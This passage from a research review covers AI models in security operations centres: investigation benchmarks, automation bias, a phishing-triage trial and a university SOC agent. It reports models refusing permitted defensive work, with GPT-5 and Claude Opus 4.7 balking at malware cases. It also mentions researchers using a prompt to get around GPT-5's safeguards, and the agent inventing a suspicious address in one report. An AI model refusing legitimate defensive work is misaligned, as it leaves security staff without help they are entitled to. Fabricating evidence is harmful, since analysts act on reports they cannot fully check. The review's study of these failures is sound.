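The models were clearly better at finding visible traces than hidden ones. On average they scored 75.4% for malicious files, processes and addresses, which tend to raise alerts, and 58.8% for persistence mechanisms, which let an intruder return after a reboot or clean-up. Persistence mechanisms often sit in ordinary configuration files and produce no activity until they run, so an agent has to search the whole disk for them. These scores compare visible and hidden traces only indirectly, because some persistence mechanisms did raise alerts, particularly on the easier servers.

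The agents still did far better than a conventional scanner, which compares the disk with lists of known malware and bad settings. The scanner scored 2.1% on persistence, while even the weakest model scored 38.4%.

Repair plans had a similar weakness. The agents usually suggested an obvious first step, such as deleting the malicious file, but left out the rest, such as changing stolen passwords or checking that the server still worked. GPT-5.5 scored 70.7% for finding problems but only 36.0% for planning.

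Much of this seems to be a matter of procedure. Wang and colleagues gave some models written instructions based on how experienced responders work, with no information about the test servers. Claude Opus 4.7's score for finding persistence mechanisms rose from 68% to 88%, and GPT-5.4's planning score on the cryptocurrency case rose from 26% to 83%. But on two of the servers, GLM-5.1 scored 11 to 12 points lower with the instructions, probably because it stopped once it had covered the categories on the list. A checklist therefore works best with an instruction to keep looking after the last item.

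Three language models, including Claude Opus 4.7 itself, graded the reports. This does not appear to have distorted the results much. The researchers found no sign that the judges favoured their own companies' models, and a security expert who graded 60 checkpoints came within one point of the judges' scores on 98% of them.

### Why guided questions flatter a model

SIABENCH's questions give the agent some of the same help as an alert. The question "What is the IP responsible for conducting the port scan activity?" assumes that a scan took place, so the researchers tried to reduce this help by asking whether there was any evidence of scanning and, if so, from which address. GPT-4o-mini had named the wrong machine after looking at traffic volumes, but with the new question it counted connection attempts by port and named the right one. Even the new question tells the agent to look for port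 scans, though, and in a real incident nobody would have told it that.

In another example, a single word in the question revealed what to search for. The original question asked for the address of the PHP file, a kind of web program, that an attacker had visited. Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched the computer's memory for ".php" and found the address at once. When the question mentioned only "a file", the model searched the same evidence for programs and compressed archives, found nothing, and reported no sign of a visit.

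Jajodia and colleagues acknowledge that SIABENCH's questions guide the model and do not capture the open, branching investigation that experts do. They chose the questions to match the work of a junior analyst, who also receives specific questions from senior colleagues. The scores are therefore a fair measure of how well a model would help a senior analyst who asks it specific questions, but they overstate how well it would investigate alone.

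*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a benchmark by Chona and colleagues in which agents had to find malicious events in raw Windows logs without hints. It reports that leading models failed badly. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) reports that models did better when they followed a fixed sequence of investigative steps than when they reasoned freely.

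ExCyTIn-Bench, another benchmark, has agents answer questions by querying a database of security logs. According to *DiagChain* (2026), even strong models fall well short of a perfect score, and their results depend on how many links separate the starting point from the answer and how much of the database they have to search. *CT0* (2026) offers a direct way to measure how much an agent relies on alerts. One of its two modes removes the alert and incident tables from the ExCyTIn-Bench database, leaving the agent only the underlying logs. A SOC could do the same with its own past incidents and compare the agent's answers with and without those tables.

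### Newer models

Newer models investigate much better than older ones. On SIABENCH, the average score rose from 57.9% with GPT-4o to 80.7% with GPT-5. On SecRespond, DeepSeek's score for finding problems rose from 59.2% with V3.2 to 73.2% with V4 Pro, and OpenAI's from 60.7% with GPT-5.4 to 70.7% with GPT-5.5. OpenAI's planning score rose less, from 33.2% to 36.0%, and Kimi K2.6 planned worse than K2.5.

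The leading models of autumn 2026 are newer than any of these and will probably score higher. Some of the weaknesses may already be smaller, particularly those that written instructions reduced. But a better model cannot recover a log that nobody kept, and it will still need something to prompt it to search beyond the alert.

Models also sometimes refuse defensive work. GPT-5 treated some of SIABENCH's defensive questions as violations of its usage policy, and the researchers had to use a prompt designed to get around its safeguards. Claude Opus 4.7 refused every attempt at a SecRespond case about a self-spreading malicious software package. Its 72.4% average excludes that case, and counting the refusals as zero would lower it to about 65%, below the 68% of its predecessor, Opus 4.6. A SOC should find out before an incident whether its model will work on malware, and keep a second model ready.

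Paying for more reasoning does not reliably improve a model's results. *Choose your fighter* (Bianco, 2026) tested 66 combinations of Anthropic and OpenAI models and reasoning settings at Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group. The models searched 80,054 log records with ordinary command-line tools and had to judge whether the records were real or artificial. This task needs many of the same steps as an incident investigation, though it isn't one. More reasoning often raised the cost without improving the result, and sometimes made the result worse. Some combinations with a good median score occasionally did poorly. Since a SOC usually investigates an incident only once, it should look at a model's worst test runs as well as its typical ones.

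## How analysts use and check the output

Even a strong model gives wrong answers about some incidents, so an analyst has to check its work before acting on it. A model therefore saves time only if checking an answer takes less time than doing the work, as Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, point out. Answers that fail the check tighten the condition, because the analyst then has to do the work as well:

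```
average checking time  <  manual time × share of answers that pass
```

If a ticket takes 15 minutes by hand and four out of five drafts are good enough to use, the model saves time only if waiting for a draft and checking it together take less than 12 minutes on average.

Some model output is much easier to check than the rest. An analyst can see at a glance whether a paragraph the model tidied still has the right meaning, but confirming that the model found every relevant event means repeating the search. Analysts can also save time by barely checking, and nothing will seem to go wrong for a while because most alerts are false alarms.

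### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly, even when other evidence contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on models that look for flaws in software, distinguishes two kinds of error that this causes. Errors of commission occur when people follow wrong advice, for example by disconnecting a computer that a model wrongly named as infected. Errors of omission occur when people miss a problem because the model did not flag it.

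The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as AI-generated. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. In *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, Tilbury and Flowerday (2024) warned that more automation in these centres would increase the risk of such errors.

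*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes Microsoft's trial of its own agent, which triages emails that employees report as suspicious. The trial measured the agent's effect on 167 security analysts, who each judged 25 emails. One group worked without the agent, and another saw its verdicts and reasons. A third received the emails in the agent's order of priority but did not know the agent had ranked them.

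The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted some. Each set included one malicious email marked as harmless and one harmless email marked as malicious, with a made-up justification that did not obviously conflict with the email. The table shows how often the analysts' own judgement was wrong.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Analysts without the agent | Analysts who saw the verdict |
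|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 18% | 12% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 35% | 14% |
| Malicious | Harmless (planted mistake) | 17% | 46% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted mistake) | 48% | 54% |

The differences in the top and bottom rows could be due to chance. The agent's correct verdicts on harmless emails more than halved the analysts' mistakes, but when it wrongly called malicious emails harmless, analysts missed almost three times as many of them. Microsoft had told the analysts that about 5% of the agent's "harmless" verdicts were wrong, so a general warning about accuracy was evidently not enough.

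The agent had originally classified the planted emails correctly, so they may have been easier than the emails it actually misclassifies. Analysts working alone would probably miss more of those, so seeing a wrong verdict might make less difference. The trial also covered only emails, which an analyst can judge in a couple of minutes. Checking a verdict on network traffic usually takes longer, which gives analysts more reason to skip it.

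In normal use, Microsoft's product closes the emails that the agent judges harmless. Bono argues that people would add little by reading them, because analysts who see the verdict mostly agree with it. But these analysts still caught 54% of the planted malicious emails, all of which would be missed if the product closed them. Microsoft measured the agent's precision and recall at about 80%, and about 12% of reported emails were malicious. At those rates, roughly one in 37 of the emails the agent clears is malicious, and an analyst who sees the verdicts would read about 70 cleared emails to catch one. Reading them may be worth the time for an executive's mailbox, but probably not for everyone's.

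Explanations do not reliably prevent over-reliance. According to *Trusting the Tool*, research on AI-assisted decisions has found that they can increase it, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. This takes more time, so a SOC would probably do it only for a sample of alerts or for the most serious ones.

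### What analysts ask a model

Analysts who can choose how to use a model seldom ask it for a verdict. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked at eSentire, which monitors other organisations' networks.

About 31% of the queries were about commands, often in the form "what does this do" followed by a line the analyst had found in a log. Another 22% asked the model to write or edit text, such as "make this better", and 11% were about code, scripts and search patterns. Only about 4% asked for a judgement, such as whether something was malicious. Of the 950 queries about commands, 3% asked for a judgement, and these came from just seven analysts.

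Most conversations were short. Three quarters of the 532 conversations with more than one query had two or three. An analyst might ask what a command does, ask about one of its options, and go back to the investigation. Use grew from fewer than ten queries a day in the first months to more than 30 in early 2024, but one analyst sent about 600 of the queries, and 34 of the 45 analysts used the model only lightly.

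Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer evidence to recommendations and want to make the decision themselves. The set-up probably also discouraged analysts from asking for verdicts. The model had no access to the company's systems, and company rules barred analysts from giving it confidential data, so it often lacked the evidence for a verdict. The 4% also understates how often analysts received something close to a verdict, because the model's answers about commands often pointed out suspicious behaviour and recommended next steps even when analysts hadn't asked for this.

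The study has no data on whether GPT-4's answers were right, or whether they made investigations faster or better. A few analysts seem to have stopped using GPT-4 after bad experiences, one after two wrong answers in a row and another after it refused a request. Two others kept using it despite apparent errors. Answers to the most common requests are fairly easy to check, because an analyst can look up a command's options in its documentation and tell whether an edited paragraph still has the right meaning.

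### A companion in a university SOC

Banstola and colleagues give the most detailed record of what analysts do with a model's work. During a 14-month study, two doctoral students worked as tier 1 analysts in the SOC of a large university and built an agent called the Companion around the routine they had learned. When an analyst gives it a ticket number, it looks up the outside address in threat databases, searches the logs for the internal machine involved, finds out whose device it is, and drafts a report in the SOC's usual format. Its tools can only read data, so a failed run wastes time but does not change any system. The Companion mostly ran on GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model small enough to run on a computer inside the SOC, which kept names and internal addresses from leaving the university.

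Other analysts could use the Companion during the last four months, and six of them did, on 108 tickets up to 31 July 2026. The researchers compared each draft with the report the analyst filed.

| Part of the draft | Tickets where the analyst kept it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Text, in whole or in part | 98 | 91% |
| Verdict | 72 | 67% |
| Recommended action | 74 | 69% |

The 91% includes 35 reports that used the draft word for word and 63 that used some of it. Analysts mostly either used the draft almost unchanged or wrote their own report. Textual similarity to the draft was at least 95% for 59 reports and less than 75% for 28. Even a report written from scratch scored about 50%, because it contained the same addresses and names.

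Analysts often kept the investigation but deleted the recommended action. They deleted it from 34 tickets, of which 24 had a draft verdict of "uncertain" and 10 of "malicious". In two of these cases someone had already carried out the action. The analysts therefore used the Companion much as people at eSentire used GPT-4, as a source of evidence for their own decisions.

### Why screenshots mattered

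At first the Companion reported the results of its lookups as text. The text was correct, but analysts didn't want to rely on it. One repeated every lookup by hand, so the Companion saved that analyst no time. The analysts used it on only three tickets in the first four weeks.

The researchers then had the program behind the Companion open the web page for each lookup and attach a screenshot to the draft, like those analysts always included in their own reports. The language model could invent a sentence about what a threat database shows, but it could produce only text, so any image had to come from the real page. An analyst could check a lookup by glancing at the screenshot.

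After the researchers introduced screenshots, analysts kept at least some of them on 95 of the next 105 tickets. Median similarity between draft and report rose from 50.0% to 96.7%, although the first figure comes from only three tickets. In the last four weeks of the record, the Companion handled 47.9% of the SOC's tickets. The screenshots may not explain the whole increase, because analysts had also had time to get used to the tool and the researchers improved the report layout in July. But the researchers saw attitudes change soon after introducing the screenshots, which is reasonable evidence that the screenshots mattered.

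A screenshot confirms that a lookup took place, but the lookup may be irrelevant to the case. In one ticket, a Windows machine had contacted a harmless service that tells a computer its public address. Some malware uses such services, and the alert linked to a malware sample as background reading. The Companion looked up that sample and reported it as though it had been found on the machine. A screenshot of the sample's page would have been genuine but misleading. In the same draft, the Companion also reported that a search of the machine had found no matching activity, so the analyst had to notice the contradiction.

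On another ticket, the Companion invented a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any lookup. The address fitted the pattern in the alert and looked real, and the analyst discovered the problem only by asking where it had come from. The researchers found no other invented evidence in the 108 transcripts, but analysts asked the Companion for raw evidence on only six tickets, so they might have missed other cases had there been any.

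### What the analysts knew

The Companion was more cautious than the analysts. It labelled 40 alerts "uncertain", and the analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 came from a single rule, which looks for the default names of Cloudflare tunnels in the readable start of an encrypted connection. A tunnel makes a program on a private computer reachable from the internet. Attackers use tunnels, so the rule is useful, but students at this university also often set them up on their own devices. The analysts knew this, but it wasn't in any database the Companion could search.

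A SOC could write this knowledge into the Companion's instructions, which analysts were able to edit. The wording would need care, because "Tunnels are harmless here" would lead the Companion to clear an intruder's tunnel from a payroll server too. With "tunnels from student devices are usually harmless", the Companion would first have to find out whose device it was. When analysts delete the Companion's statement of uncertainty, as they did on 26 tickets, they should also give the reason in the report, so that later readers can tell whether they relied on local knowledge or were in a hurry.

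Analysts changed 36 of the Companion's verdicts, which Banstola and colleagues take as a sign that they did not trust it blindly. The published counts only partly support this. Analysts made 34 of the verdicts milder, raised the other two from "uncertain" to "malicious", and kept all 38 "benign" verdicts. The Companion may have been right all 38 times, which is plausible when most alerts are harmless. But analysts may also have accepted some wrong "benign" verdicts, as analysts in Microsoft's trial tended to do. Nobody independently checked the tickets, so the study doesn't show which explanation is right.

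### How much time it saved

The researchers estimate that the Companion saved its three main users 30% to 50% of their time per ticket. The table compares the measured times with each analyst's estimate, made before using the Companion, of how long the work took manually.

| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the Companion | Analyst's estimate by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes |
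| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour for a new kind of case |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes for routine tickets, 20 to 30 for complex ones |

The measured times include interruptions, so the work took less time than the table shows. The manual times are estimates, and people often misjudge how long a familiar task takes. A3's saving looks reliable, but A2's could be anywhere from almost nothing to half the time. A5 later reported saving ten minutes a ticket, which is impossible for routine tickets because they take only eight minutes. Kramer and colleagues timed both methods in Google's experiment, and the saving from editing a model's summary was small enough to be due to chance.

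The analysts also chose which tickets to give to the Companion, and may have picked the ones it handled well. The SOC's managers allowed only experienced analysts to use it, to reduce the risk that errors would go unnoticed. Three people handled 100 of the 108 tickets, and the researchers who judged the tool had also built it. The figures are good evidence that a small group of willing, experienced analysts found the Companion useful. They don't show how a new analyst would do with it, or whether analysts closed the tickets correctly.

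*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experience at a multinational company. Two doctoral students spent six months with its SOC and worked with the analysts to build tools for finding root causes, identifying devices and writing queries. The analysts were sceptical at first but later used the tools regularly. The two studies share two senior researchers and the same method, so they do not independently confirm each other. Both suggest that analysts are more likely to adopt a tool that fits the way they already work, but neither measured whether the analysts' decisions improved.

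### Expert review of generated rules

Detection rules are a harder case for checking, because a rule can load without an error and still be useless. An invented example for Snort or Suricata:

```
alert tcp any any -> any 80 (msg:"Login attack"; content:"login"; sid:1000001;)
```

This rule is valid, but it would raise an alert on nearly every unencrypted login page. A program can check the syntax instantly, but someone who knows the attack and the network has to judge whether the rule finds the attack and little else.

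In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) gave 27 open models descriptions of a network's devices and their known flaws, along with sample attack code in some runs, and asked for Snort rules. When Snort rejected a rule, the system returned the error to the model and let it try again. The largest models, with about 70 billion parameters, reached up to 90% valid rules, while the smallest produced none. Retries accounted for much of this success, as only 22% of the rules from Llama 3.3 70B, one of the best models, were valid on the first attempt.

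Ten experts then judged rules written by DeepSeek-R1 70B for particular networks. They considered only 37.5% correct and ready to use. Their main complaint was that the rules were too general and would cause false alarms. Most rules just looked for a piece of text, as in the example above. Professional rules usually also specify where in the packet the text must appear, or which part of a web request must contain it. The experts found logical errors in 12% of cases.

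If an expert had to rewrite every rejected rule from scratch, using the models would save time only if checking a rule took less than 37.5% of the time needed to write one, or about 22 minutes for a rule that takes an hour. In practice an expert would repair many of the rejected rules, so checking could take somewhat longer and still save time. This may be why the participants saw the models as useful for drafting and checking rules, but not for producing them without an expert. They gave the system a usability score of 67 out of 100, about average for the questionnaire.

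The experts judged the rules by reading them, and nobody ran the rules against recorded attacks and normal traffic. Only 17 of the 137 people the researchers contacted replied. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so a current model would probably do better.

*Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (2025) reports a more favourable result. It compared rules for detecting malicious emails from two sources: ADÉ, a model-based system, and experts writing for the security company Sublime Security. Changed attacks could evade the two sets of rules about equally easily. The comparison is loose because ADÉ worked from a single example email, while the experts wrote their rules to cover a broad type of behaviour. The study's advantage is that it measured how the rules performed instead of asking for opinions. A SOC can also measure performance by testing each new rule on old traffic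 and on a recording of the attack the rule should find.

### Supporters and sceptics

In *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 892 Reddit posts from December 2022 to September 2025 about language models in SOC work, and sorted the opinions by topic.

| Topic | Favourable | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the tools can do | 174 | 97 |
| Speed and workload | 54 | 10 |
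| Reliability | 3 | 55 |
| Security and privacy | 6 | 46 |
| Working without supervision | 6 | 41 |
| Cost | 5 | 30 |

The researchers could not verify that the posters were security staff, and Reddit users may be more enthusiastic about new technology than most. People also rarely post to report that a tool was reliable. The counts therefore give a rough idea of what practitioners worry about but are a poor measure of how often the tools fail.

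Among posts that discussed adoption, the share describing actual use rose from 27% in the year to September 2024 to 58% in the following eleven months. People used models mostly for scripts and queries (28%) and reports (26%), and less for triage and incident response (18%). Only five posts described letting a model handle whole classes of work unsupervised.

Supporters mainly point to speed. One experienced analyst reported that a model had cut triage from about 45 minutes to under two, with people still approving any action. But a practitioner whose company replaced its automation software with a model-based system spent nearly four times as much effort correcting the model as handling incidents. Another used a model to write search patterns for firewall rules and, after checking and correcting them, was not sure this had saved any time. Both sides may well be right about their own work,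 since a model can save time on thousands of similar alerts but waste it on a few unusual ones.

Practitioners also disagree about the cause of the errors. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* reports interviews with 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations, held between January 2025 and April 2026. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft because it had no information about them. About half of the participants blamed wrong answers on such missing information and concluded that SOCs need to organise their data before they can expect good results. The tunnel alerts at the university support this view, but the malware sample that the Companion misplaced does not, because the alert and the logs already contained everything needed to avoid the mistake.

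Some participants wanted models to respond to attacks automatically. One argued that locking an account by mistake does little harm because an administrator can unlock it the next day, while a delayed response may let an attacker continue. A security chief at a company with more than 150,000 employees already used a model for part of the response when an account logged in from two places too far apart to travel between in the time. Another analyst considered automated actions too risky. The argument for automation is strongest for actions that are easy to undo and much weaker for actions such as isolating a server that customers depend on.

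Most participants wanted models to lean towards false alarms and leave the final decision to a person. This reduces missed attacks only if people have time to read the extra alerts. At the university, analysts spent much of their effort downgrading verdicts that were already too cautious. Real attacks are rare in most alert queues, so a more cautious model could easily overload the people who are supposed to catch its mistakes.

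The participants were also concerned that junior analysts, who have the most to gain from a model's explanations, are the least able to spot its errors. Nath and colleagues add that models are taking over the entry-level work where people learn to spot errors. But practice at a particular task may matter more than years of experience. In Microsoft's trial, analysts with less than a year's experience found more of the malicious emails than senior analysts did, probably because juniors triage such emails more often.

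The interviewees rated over-reliance as the greatest risk, ahead of hallucinations. They named seven human causes:

- lack of expertise
- loss of practice in checking things independently
- trust that grows until people stop questioning the answers
- time pressure
- exhaustion
- explanations that sound convincing even when they are wrong
- a weaker sense of personal responsibility for a shared decision

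A few admitted that they didn't always check a model's output. One manager said that after the answers have been good for a while, people skip one review and then another, until the model is making the decisions without anyone having agreed to it. One of the university analysts said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion", which might reflect well-earned trust or the start of this process.

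The participants' main remedy was human review, but review becomes less careful in the way the manager described. Most other safeguards were still only planned. Nearly all participants mentioned giving the model relevant documents to consult, but only one reported doing it. A SOC can test its own reviewers with Bono's method. It takes a few old attacks whose outcome it knows, attaches a plausible explanation of why each is harmless, and adds them to the queue without telling the analysts which they are. A drop from eight catches in ten to five would show the SOC that review has become less careful, before a real attacker takes advantage.
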